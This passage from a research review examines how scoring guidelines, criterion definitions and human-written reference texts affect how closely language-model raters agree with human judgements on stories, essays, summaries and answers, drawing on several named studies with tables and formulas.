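Most guidelines define the criterion and then describe each score. The definition can change what the model rates. HANNA defines empathy as how well the reader understood the characters' emotions, but a model that sees only the word "empathy" might instead rate how kindly the characters treat each other. The score descriptions specify how well a text must meet the criterion to get each score.

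Some researchers have compared full guidelines with a prompt that names and defines the criterion, others with a prompt that only names it, and others with a prompt that does neither. The same guidelines can look more or less useful depending on how much the comparison prompt already explains.

### From no instructions to full guidelines

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much of a rater model's agreement with people comes from its instructions. They used eight collections of human-rated texts, with 34 criteria in all. Two, HANNA and TheNextChapter, contain stories, and the others contain summaries, chat replies, worked reasoning problems and answers to general questions. None of the prompts included a reference text or asked for an explanation. The researchers averaged 20 answers per text at a temperature of 0.3 and compared four set-ups.

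| Set-up | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | The task and the text, with no request for a score |
| Generic | The same, plus an instruction to rate the quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good) |
| Name only | The same, plus the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality" |
| Full guidelines | The name, a definition and a description of every score |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ written in response to a task $x$, it is

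$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is low when the model gives each next token a high probability. If people also give high scores to texts with low perplexity, a model can match human ratings to some extent without following any instructions.

The next table shows Pearson's $r$ with human scores, averaged over all criteria. The perplexity cells for the two GPT models are empty in the paper.

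| Rater model | Perplexity | Generic | Name only | Full guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the correlation by an average of 0.037 over these six models, and adding the rest of the guidelines raised it by another 0.017. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from the guidelines once it had the criterion's name, and Phi-3 got worse. The two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more than 0.05 each. So small models don't always struggle with guidelines, although the HANNA experiment might suggest that they do.

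Nearly all the improvement came from three collections. Replacing the name alone with full guidelines raised the average correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 on HANNA, from 0.273 to 0.340 on TheNextChapter and from 0.349 to 0.392 on the reasoning problems. On the other five, it changed by between −0.014 and 0.007. HANNA's noisy human scores limit a perfect model to an average correlation of about 0.63, so the guidelines took the models from roughly 42% to 51% of the attainable correlation on that collection.

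The guidelines helped most with criteria that concern the reader's involvement, such as surprise and empathy. Murugadoss and colleagues attribute this to how unusual these criteria are. A model has probably learned what people mean by fluent text, but it needs the guidelines to apply one research team's definition of "empathy".

For individual criteria, the correlation with human scores sometimes rose or fell a lot. For insightfulness, it fell from 0.444 with the name alone to 0.339 with full guidelines. For groundedness in chat replies, it fell for four of the six models, including GPT-4 Turbo (0.365 to 0.318). For harmlessness, it rose from 0.749 to 0.928, but perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with the same human scores, which suggests that those scores cover very few texts. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

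The perplexity results also bear on what rater models measure without instructions on what to look for. On HANNA, perplexity reached 0.237 and the generic prompt 0.232. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different models, but it is consistent with Chhun and colleagues' suspicion that rater models mostly respond to the quality of the prose. On criteria about how well a text reads, perplexity did better than prompting, at 0.51 against 0.44.

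### Taking the criteria away

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a complete prompt and removed parts of it. Their main test used BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of human-rated answers to nine kinds of task, including reasoning and following instructions. The complete prompt contained the criterion, descriptions of all five scores and a reference answer that would deserve a 5. It asked for written feedback followed by a score, and they averaged five runs. They also had GPT-4o give scores without feedback. The table shows the correlation with human scores.

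| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.664 |
| Without criteria | 0.591 | 0.555 | 0.570 |
| Without reference | 0.638 | 0.581 | 0.641 |
| Without either | 0.487 | 0.346 | 0.422 |

For both models, removing the criteria lowered agreement more than removing the reference did. The losses of 0.075 and 0.086 are also larger than most of the changes Murugadoss and colleagues found. One likely reason is that BIGGEN-Bench's criteria are written by hand for each question, so they can specify what a good answer to that question must contain, whereas HANNA's description of a 3 for surprise is the same for every story. The paper's criteria also include the statement of what to rate, so removing them left the model without even a criterion's name.

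The criteria and the reference partly substitute for each other. Adding the criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 when it had the reference and by 0.151 when it didn't. For Llama, the gains were 0.086 and 0.235. A test of guidelines will therefore tend to find a larger effect if the prompt has nothing else showing what a good text looks like.

Feedback shows a similar pattern. It made practically no difference when the prompt contained the criteria. When the prompt left them out, feedback raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.021 if the model was given the reference and by 0.065 if it wasn't. This supports the idea that an explanation helps a model work out a standard that isn't in the prompt.

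Yamauchi and colleagues then removed some of the score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though it was barely better than describing all five. The model may be able to infer the middle scores from descriptions of the two ends. Leaving out the middle descriptions could save researchers work, since the difference between a 3 and a 4 is often the hardest to put into words. The result may not carry over to guidelines whose middle scores contain separate rules, such as HANNA's checklist for complexity.

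Without the researchers' criteria, GPT-4o applied its own standard just as consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.909 across five runs, compared with 0.908 with the complete prompt. Its self-consistency therefore couldn't be used to detect that the criteria were missing. On EvalBiasBench, a second collection with deliberately misleading answers, adding criteria raised alpha from 0.839 to 0.865 for GPT-4o and from 0.725 to 0.768 for Llama. GPT-4o had written those criteria, and the test didn't compare the scores with people's.

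Averaging several runs helped with every prompt, but it did not make up for missing criteria. With the complete prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 when it always chose the most probable next token and 0.666 when the researchers averaged five random runs. Without the criteria, the average of five runs was only 0.591.

### Longer prompts for ten recent models

The models in these two studies are all from 2024 or earlier. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on sentences that another model had written. Ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, and 15 people rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity, on a scale of 1 to 7.

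The minimal prompt gave only the task and the meaning of a few points on the scale. The short prompt added fuller instructions and three examples with scores. The long prompt added detailed scoring instructions, a set of principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. The researchers combined each prompt with four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and ten models, for a total of 120 rater set-ups per task.

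The longer prompts made practically no difference for sentiment. For toxicity, on which people agreed less with each other, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.910 with the minimal prompt to 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one.

Part of this gain came from correcting the models' misuse of one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. On that scale, the models rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average. A score of 0 is the midpoint and should mean moderate toxicity, but the models probably treated it as "neutral" and rated harmless sentences too close to it. The long prompt defined each number. It reduced the average size of the bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points across all four scales, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 without the −3 to 3 scale.

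The −3 to 3 scale explains less of the improvement on single sentences. Changing only the length of the prompt shifted the mean absolute error for toxicity by 0.12 points on average, and by 0.10 points without that scale, so the longer prompt did more than correct the misread zero.

However, the guidelines may not have caused the rest of the improvement. The long prompt's examples came from sentences that people had rated with little disagreement, so the model received samples of human judgment as well as written rules.

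### A stricter rater is not always a more accurate one

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second task, the rater models checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions. They received each question, the answer and the correct solution, and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers measured leniency as the share of a rater's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. The table combines all ten models at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The two middle columns follow from the number of errors and the leniency.

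| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The raters made more errors with the long prompt (475, up from 406), even though their leniency fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. They accepted only a quarter fewer wrong answers and rejected three times as many right ones.

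The wording of the long prompt probably explains this. The rater had to check the reasoning as well as the final result, and reject an answer with one critical error even if the result looked plausible. This changed what counted as correct, so a rater following the prompt could reject an answer whose result matched the solution.

It is less certain that those rejections were errors, because the researchers based the correct verdicts partly on the raters' own judgements. If at least 90% of the 60 rater set-ups agreed on an answer, their verdict was treated as correct, and people settled only the remaining 47 cases. A strict rater that rejected an answer for a real flaw would therefore be marked wrong if most of the others accepted it. On the 124 answers where the raters agreed almost unanimously, errors rose from 47 with the minimal prompt to 159 with the long one, and 87% of those 159 were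 rejections.

The effect of the long prompt also varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 errors with the minimal prompt and 76 with the long one, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash, by far the most lenient model, improved from 76 errors to 63. Strict guidelines may help an overly lenient rater but harm an already balanced one.

### Full and shortened guidelines for grading essays

Essay grading is a useful test because examiners have long used detailed written guidelines. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) had four models grade 12,100 essays by English learners from 0 to 5. One prompt included the official guidelines (375 words), another included a shortened version (78 words), and the third only told the model to rate the response, without giving any criteria.

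Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B agreed better with the experts when given guidelines, but the length of the guidelines hardly mattered. Compared with the short version, the full version improved agreement by less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama and made no significant difference for GPT-4o mini. But Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed best with the experts without guidelines and worst with the full version, because it gave higher scores as the guidelines became more detailed.

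Yoshida measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts the square of the distance between two scores, so that a miss by two points is four times as bad as a miss by one. Let $r$ be Pearson's correlation, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviations of the model's and the human scores, and $d$ the difference between their means. Then this kappa equals

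$$\kappa_w = \frac{2r\sigma_m\sigma_h}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2 + d^2}$$

If a model becomes harsher or more generous than people, $d$ grows and kappa falls, even if the model ranks the essays exactly as before. Gemini's increasingly generous scores could have lowered its kappa this way.

The same formula helps make sense of the mixed results in a larger study, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), which compared short prompts with full guidelines on three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 has one overall score per essay, ELLIPSE has scores for six traits, such as grammar and cohesion, and DREsS has scores for three. For ELLIPSE and DREsS, the short prompts listed the trait names and the scale, while the guidelines added full descriptions. For ASAP 2.0, the short prompt asked only for an overall score.

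All five of their models agreed better with people on ASAP when given the guidelines. On the other two collections, the guidelines lowered kappa in seven of the ten combinations of model and collection, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate of the five. Each cell gives the value for the short prompt, then the value for the guidelines.

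| Collection | Kappa | Bias | Pearson's $r$ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.533 / 0.601 | −0.39 / −0.05 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.321 / 0.235 | −0.66 / −0.83 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| DREsS | 0.414 / 0.394 | −0.19 / −0.34 | 0.47 / 0.47 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for $r$, using the paper's kappa, bias and standard deviations for each trait. It is approximate because the paper averages these figures over two parts of each collection. The guidelines seem to have had almost no effect on how this model ranked the essays. They helped on ASAP by making the model's scores less harsh and more spread out, and hurt on the other two collections mostly by making its scores harsher.

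For example, kappa for cohesion in ELLIPSE fell from 0.566 to 0.412 as the model's average score moved from 0.12 to 0.55 points below the human average, but the calculated correlation stayed at about 0.59. Researchers can correct a uniform shift like this with a small set of human-rated essays.

Kucia and colleagues suggest instead that long descriptions of several traits at once confuse the model. This could still be true for some traits, since the calculated correlation for syntax fell from 0.55 to 0.49. It could also be true of the weaker models, for which the paper gives no standard deviations. The researchers also point out that their prompts did not give the writers' age or level of English. Many human raters adjust their expectations to the writer, while a model may apply a description of excellent English literally and grade a learner like a native speaker.

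### When a definition differs from the usual meaning of a word

Guidelines are useful only if the model follows them when they differ from what it would do without them. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when sorting political texts into categories. They swapped the definitions among the labels, so that "rally" might be defined as a march. A model that follows the definitions should then call a march a "rally".

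The small model Mistral-7B seldom followed the new definition. On news reports of protests, it did so in 10.8% of cases and kept the label's usual meaning in 55.8%. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the figures were 12.9% and 20.9%, and on sentences from party platforms, 3.2% and 30.3%. Most of its remaining choices matched neither meaning. This is an extreme test, because real guidelines rarely give a word an entirely different meaning. Larger models may also follow such instructions better.

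The same paper also compared ordinary definitions with labels alone. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Definitions raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.591 to 0.704 on political violence, where the categories depend partly on who attacked whom. On protests, where names such as "rally" and "march" are largely self-explanatory, the score fell slightly from 0.664 to 0.652. This fits Murugadoss and colleagues' results, where guidelines helped most with criteria whose names were the least self-explanatory.

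HANNA's rule that a nonsensical ending gets a 1 for surprise is a small conflict of this kind. The rule may help little if a model keeps to the everyday meaning of "surprise", as Mistral-7B did with its labels, but ChatGPT's improvement on this criterion suggests that some models take the rule into account.

Clearer guidelines can also improve the human ratings that serve as the standard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 models classified the same texts twice, the second time with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with the people reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the new version. For the other models, some of the gain probably came about because the people's answers were more consistent and so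 easier to match. HANNA's human scores were the same whichever prompt the models received, so guidelines could not help there by making the human scores more consistent.

Clarifying the guidelines isn't enough if the new wording settles an open question differently from how people would. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying guidelines without using human ratings made models agree more with each other but not more with people.

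### Why the two tests on HANNA disagree

Murugadoss and colleagues found that giving the model guidelines raised its agreement with human raters on the HANNA stories, while Chhun and colleagues found that the same guidelines tended to lower it. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | Chhun and colleagues | Murugadoss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison prompt | Name, one-line definition, request for an explanation | Name |
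| What the guidelines prompt added | Five score descriptions | Definition and five score descriptions |
| Rater models | Three small open models and ChatGPT | Several, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo |
| Runs per story | 3, at a temperature of 0.7 or 1 | 20, at 0.3 |
| Measure | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pearson's $r$ |

The comparison prompt is probably the most important difference. Chhun and colleagues' shorter prompt already included the definitions that empathy meant understanding the characters' emotions and that surprise concerned the ending. Murugadoss and colleagues defined their criteria only in the full guidelines, so their gain of 0.056 includes the effects of both the definition and the score descriptions. If the definition produced most of the gain, the two results are compatible. Defining a criterion would help, but adding five score descriptions to a prompt that already defines it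 would bring little benefit or some harm.

Two of the other studies are consistent with this. In Yoshida's test, 78 words of guidelines did nearly as well as 375, and in Yamauchi and colleagues' test, descriptions of the middle scores didn't improve the results. However, Yoshida didn't test a definition without score descriptions, and neither study used stories.

The choice of models could also have mattered, but we can't tell how much from the published figures. Murugadoss and colleagues report results for each model across all eight collections and for each collection across all models, so it is unclear which models gained on HANNA. Size alone doesn't convincingly explain the difference between the studies, because their two small models benefited more from guidelines overall than GPT-4 Turbo did, and versions of Mistral 7B had opposite results in the two studies. However, those versions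 differ in training, and newer small models may cope better with long prompts than the ones Chhun and colleagues used.

The number of runs is a less likely explanation. Averaging 20 runs removes more noise than averaging three, but guidelines added too little noise in Chhun and colleagues' test to explain much.

The choice of coefficient may have contributed too, because stories with very high or very low scores affect Pearson's $r$ more than Kendall's $\tau$. If guidelines led a model to give the worst stories a 1 but to rank the mediocre ones less accurately, $r$ could rise while $\tau$ fell. Researchers could check this by calculating both from the same ratings.

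A direct test would run the same models on HANNA with five prompts: the criterion's name alone, the name with a definition, the definition with descriptions of scores 1 and 5, the full guidelines, and the definition with irrelevant text as long as the full guidelines. Comparing the first two prompts would show whether the definition helps, and comparing the second and last would show whether length alone does harm. Researchers should also report the mean scores, because the essay results suggest that guidelines may change how harshly a model scores even when they don't change its ranking of the stories.

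## Does showing a human-written reference text help?

A reference text helps most when the rated text can be correct or incorrect and the reference is correct. It has helped less with open-ended writing, and in two tests on stories, a human-written reference lowered rater models' agreement with people on individual texts. Rater models gained more from a reference when the prompt explained how to use it.

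### What a reference text is for

A rater model can treat a reference text as a correct answer to check against, as an example of good quality, or as a target to resemble. Researchers often don't specify in the prompt which use they intend.

Checking against a correct answer suits mathematics because a question usually has one right result. One question in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The lease starts in April and costs $21,000 in total. The reference answer is $7,875, which is nine months of a $10,500 annual expense. An answer that reports a different expense is wrong, however well written it is. The wording can differ, though. Under the annotation guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), an answer is correct if it means the same as a reference. If the reference is "December 20",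 then "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the addition is true, but "December" fails.

An example of good writing shows the rater what deserves a high score. The top-scoring reference answers in Yamauchi and colleagues' test could do this, and removing them lowered agreement with people.

Comparing a text with a human-written reference works for translation, because two good translations of a sentence have to say the same thing. It works badly for stories, because a rater that looks for resemblance will mark down good stories for having a different plot. In the human-written lighthouse story from the example prompt, the envelope has no stamp. Another writer could have the keeper recognize her own handwriting, and a third could have the letter arrive forty years late. All three stories could be excellent while sharing almost nothing beyond the keeper and the letter. Researchers call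 this the one-to-many problem.

### Correct, wrong and self-written answers

Reference-guided grading with rater models goes back at least to MT-Bench, a collection of chat questions from 2023. Its developers found that a wrong answer could mislead a rater model even when the model reasoned before its verdict. According to *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the developers therefore had the model first answer the question, then put that answer into the rating prompt as a reference. MT-Bench does this by default for math and reasoning questions, but not for open-ended requests such as a travel blog post about Hawaii.

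The method relies on the reference being right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references GPT-4 had written for 40 of these questions and found that 15 either gave a wrong answer or reached the right one through invalid reasoning.

The researchers then tested how much such errors matter. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the answers as right or wrong. Five of the six models also rated the answers.

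Without a reference, the raters were reliable mainly on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers, its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had answered incorrectly. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised agreement to 0.86 on the first group but lowered it to 0.16 on the second, where the reference was wrong. With a human-written reference, agreement was 0.92 on the first group and 0.83 on the second.

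Krumdick and colleagues also compared kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The table shows how well all five raters agreed with the experts when the raters judged single answers.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

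Showing raters a wrong reference was much worse than showing none, mostly because they rejected correct answers that contradicted it. In some cases, though, a rater identified the error and overruled the reference. An unrelated reference did slightly better than none overall, but this advantage is probably not real, because it did worse than none both when the rater could answer the question and when it couldn't.

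The top two rows differ by 0.08, and their margins of error (0.06 and 0.07) overlap. For questions like these, whether a reference is correct matters far more than whether a person wrote it. A researcher can have a model draft the references and pay experts only to check them. These results don't carry over directly to stories, which can't be correct in this sense.

### Human-written responses to eleven kinds of request

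In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested human-written references on a wider range of requests, including open-ended ones. They took 438 instructions of 11 types, each with a human-written response, and collected 1,752 pairs of model responses. Four annotators judged each pair without seeing the human-written response. Four rater models judged the pairs both with and without it.

The table shows how often each rater's choice matched the majority of three annotators, averaged over the four ways of picking three from four. Each cell gives the percentage without the human-written response, then with it. The last row shows how often one annotator matched the other three.

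| Rater | Closed questions | Numerical reasoning | Brainstorming | Generation | All 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.8 / 63.1 | 69.0 / 72.3 | 60.0 / 60.1 | 66.6 / 65.6 | 59.4 / 62.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.6 / 67.8 | 69.8 / 70.5 | 65.5 / 65.5 | 63.9 / 63.1 | 64.8 / 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1, small | 49.5 / 47.2 | 64.5 / 63.8 | 59.9 / 56.5 | 56.1 / 53.1 | 58.7 / 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.8 / 73.0 | 66.8 / 73.8 | 65.3 / 62.5 | 64.1 / 70.3 | 66.2 / 67.9 |
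| One annotator | 71.9 | 74.3 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 67.0 |

The three larger raters gained between 4 and 8 points on closed questions, whose answers are in a passage supplied with the question. On brainstorming, where good responses can differ completely, none of the four gained more than 0.1 points.

Generation, which includes requests such as a poem about tacos, is the type closest to story writing. Three raters did slightly worse on it when shown the human-written response, while Llama 3.1 70B improved by 6.2 points. Each type has only about 160 pairs on average, so changes of two or three points could easily be chance. The small Llama model lost accuracy in every column, perhaps because it could not use the extra text.

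For all four raters, human-written references also led to better agreement than references written by GPT-4 Turbo. Krumdick and colleagues found that authorship matters little, but they had checked the model-written references for errors, while Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's responses as they were. Some of the advantage of human-written references may therefore come from people having made fewer mistakes.

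When Lyu and colleagues asked the same raters to compare the human-written responses directly with model responses, all four strongly preferred the model responses. A human-written text can therefore improve a rater's verdicts even if the rater would prefer a model's text. But this preference is a problem for prompts that use a human text as an example of good quality, because the rater may not rate it highly.

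### Telling the rater how to use the reference

The prompts in most of these tests include a reference but little instruction on how to use it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether clearer instructions help. They had 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters choose the better response in each of 1,385 pairs that people had judged.

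The pairs came from five collections. Two belong to LLMBar, which tests whether raters recognize which response follows the instruction. In the harder one, the worse response is superficially appealing, for example because it has an engaging tone. The other three are MT-Bench, part of HREF, and a set of summaries written to detailed instructions. GPT-4o wrote all the references, and each rater saw every pair in both orders.

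| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LLMBar prompt | No | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | No | 73.7% |
| LLMBar prompt with a reference | Yes | 74.0% |
| HREF prompt with a reference | Yes | 74.8% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% |

The new prompts are RefMatch and RefEval. RefMatch has the rater treat the reference as a target and choose the response more similar to it. RefEval has the rater check the facts in each response against the reference, consider what makes the reference successful, and penalize material that goes beyond it. RefEval combines all three uses of a reference, but the rater still has to choose the response that follows the instruction better.

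RefEval scores 5.4 points higher than the researchers' own prompt without a reference. This is the fairest measure of its benefit because the two prompts share most of their wording. RefEval leads the basic prompt by 6.8 points, but 1.4 of those come from wording unrelated to references. The earlier prompts gained about two points from the same GPT-4o references (1.7 for LLMBar's and 2.3 for HREF's, which scored 72.5% without one). This supports the claim that the instructions matter, although RefEval also differs from the earlier prompts in other ways.

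The benefit varied widely between collections. On the harder LLMBar set, RefEval reached 74.9%, compared with 67.8% for the researchers' prompt without a reference. On MT-Bench, RefEval reached 76.7%, but HREF's prompt scored 76.5% without a reference.

Weaker raters gained most. RefEval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B's fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o was 87.6% accurate when it used its own references, compared with 86.8% without them. RefMatch lowered its accuracy to 84.6%, so looking for resemblance can make a strong rater less accurate even when it wrote the reference itself.

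These results suggest that weak raters benefit mainly from a stronger model's knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation because references from weaker models also helped. On four of the collections, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 85.0% with references by the smaller Mistral Nemo 12B, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's. Seeing another attempt at the task may help a rater notice requirements it would otherwise overlook, even if a less capable model wrote that attempt.

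The 11 raters also agreed with each other more often with RefEval, on 81.4% of verdicts instead of 76.6%. Some of this follows from the higher accuracy, because two raters choosing between two responses agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, an increase in accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% would by itself raise their agreement from about 61% to 67%. The observed rise is no larger, so it isn't separate evidence that references improve ratings.

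The collections mostly contain clear-cut cases. The researchers left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because verdicts on them are more subjective, and used only summaries on which all annotators agreed. The title's "non-verifiable domains" are tasks that no program can check, a much broader category than matters of taste.

### Human-edited references and pointwise scores

Two smaller tests by Shi and colleagues are closer to the case where a researcher gives a strong model a human-written text and asks it for a score.

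To find out whether better references help strong raters, the researchers improved some of GPT-4o's references for the harder LLMBar set. They randomly picked 23 of the set's 319 pairs from those GPT-4o had judged wrongly with its own reference. One researcher then revised the references for these pairs without seeing the responses or the human verdicts. The table shows four raters' accuracy on this set with the RefEval prompt and without a reference.

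| Rater | No reference | GPT-4o's references | With human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The paper concludes that high-quality human references improve even the strongest raters, but the results with the edited references are weak evidence for this. Each gain amounts to only five or six pairs. The edits could hardly have lowered GPT-4o's score, because they affected only pairs that it had already got wrong. The paper also reports a higher score for GPT-4o, 88.9%, with unedited references in what appears to be the same set-up. The other three raters' gains are more informative because the researchers didn't choose the pairs by those models' errors, but models often fail on the same pairs. All 23 texts were corrected model responses rather than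 texts that a person had written from scratch.

In the pointwise test, the raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response counted as their choice. A RefEval-style prompt raised the average accuracy of the 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. References can therefore help a rater that sees only one response at a time. But the test compares only scores for the same request, so it doesn't show whether a 4 for one request means the same as a 4 for another. Text-level correlation over a whole collection depends on that consistency.

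### References that follow the rated story

Besides the HANNA experiment, the most direct evidence on stories comes from Zhang and colleagues' *RevisEval* study. It covered four kinds of text, including short endings that models wrote for given story openings. GPT-4 scored each text without a reference, with a human-written reference, and with a revised version of the text as the reference. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between GPT-4's scores and human scores.

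| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Revised text as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Summaries | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story endings | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

Human-written references improved the ratings of translations, made little difference to those of summaries and descriptions, and clearly worsened those of story endings. With references, a small Llama model that the researchers had trained as a rater did even worse on stories, and its score fell from 0.257 to 0.088.

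The revised texts are meant to solve the one-to-many problem. A model first rewrites the text to improve it on the criterion, and the rater then compares the original with the rewrite. The two usually share a plot, so they differ mainly in what needed fixing. In the study's example, a story begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. People gave 3.8 points to the rated ending, in which the boy brings apples from his class, drops them and struggles to pick them up. In the human-written ending, he chokes at a party and spits the apple out. GPT-4 gave the rated ending a 1 when the reference was the human-written ending, and a 3 when the reference was a revision that kept the rated ending's events but told them more smoothly. It also gave a 1 with no reference, so the human-written ending did not cause the low score in this case.

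Using a revision as the reference mostly avoided the harm done by the human-written one. Compared with using no reference, it raised $\tau$ on stories by only 0.013 for GPT-4 and 0.002 for the Llama model, and it required an extra model run for each text. Revisions may suit some criteria better than others. A revision can show that a sentence is clumsy, but if it keeps a predictable plot, it doesn't give the rater an example of a more surprising one.

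Zhang and colleagues argue that a reference is more useful the more it resembles the rated text. Their data fit this at the extremes. Human-written references helped most for translations, where they scored 65 on the similarity measure, and hurt most for story endings, where they scored 13. The pattern is weaker in between. References for descriptions of data were almost as similar to the rated texts as those for translations, but didn't help.

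Results from pairwise rating also fit the one-to-many explanation. Using its own response as a reference raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.6% to 79.9% on LLMBar, whose instructions usually have one right response, but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.7% on AlpacaFarm, whose requests are more open-ended.

Showing several references might also allow for different good texts. Shi and colleagues tried this on four of their collections, where RefEval with one reference averaged 78.2% accuracy. With three references in one prompt, accuracy was 76.2% when the rater considered a text's overall similarity to all three and 74.8% when it looked for the best match to any one of them. Taking a majority vote over separate verdicts, each made with a different reference, was slightly more accurate than using a single reference, at 78.9%. The vote was not tested on stories, where it might be most useful.

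### What the human story may have done on HANNA

In the experiment by Chhun and colleagues, adding the human-written story lowered agreement on individual stories but slightly raised agreement on the ranking of systems, at least compared with the score-only prompt. Their prompt said the human story was there "only for reference" and gave no further instructions. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weak way to present a reference. It is also unclear how the raters used the story, so the explanations below are untested hypotheses.

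One possibility, raised earlier, is that the human story works as a fixed anchor, so that a very good one lowers all ten scores for its request. Suppose that the rater would give system $j$'s story for request $i$ a score of $q_{ij}$ without a reference, and that the human story shifts this score by an amount that depends on its own quality $h_i$:

$$s_{ij} = q_{ij} - \lambda h_i$$

The shifts cancel out when systems are compared but add noise across individual stories. If they are unrelated to both the original scores and the human ones, Pearson's text-level correlation falls from $r$ to

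$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)/\mathrm{Var}(q)}}$$

If the shifts vary half as much as the original scores, measured by their standard deviations, the correlation falls by about 11%.

The same model could explain why Beluga's self-consistency rose slightly with the human story. The shifts are the same in every run, so they increase the differences between stories without adding any between runs. The intraclass correlation then rises even though the scores have become less accurate. Two responses to one request share a shift, so the shift would not affect Shi and colleagues' pointwise test, in which references helped.

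This explains why the ranking of systems would stay the same, but not why it would improve. A fixed anchor might improve it by giving the rater a steadier standard for each request, which would make small differences in average quality between systems easier to detect. But it could just as well hide those differences, because people rated HANNA's human-written stories far above the rest, and next to such a story all ten generated ones may look about equally poor. The improvement was also so small and uneven that it may be due to chance.

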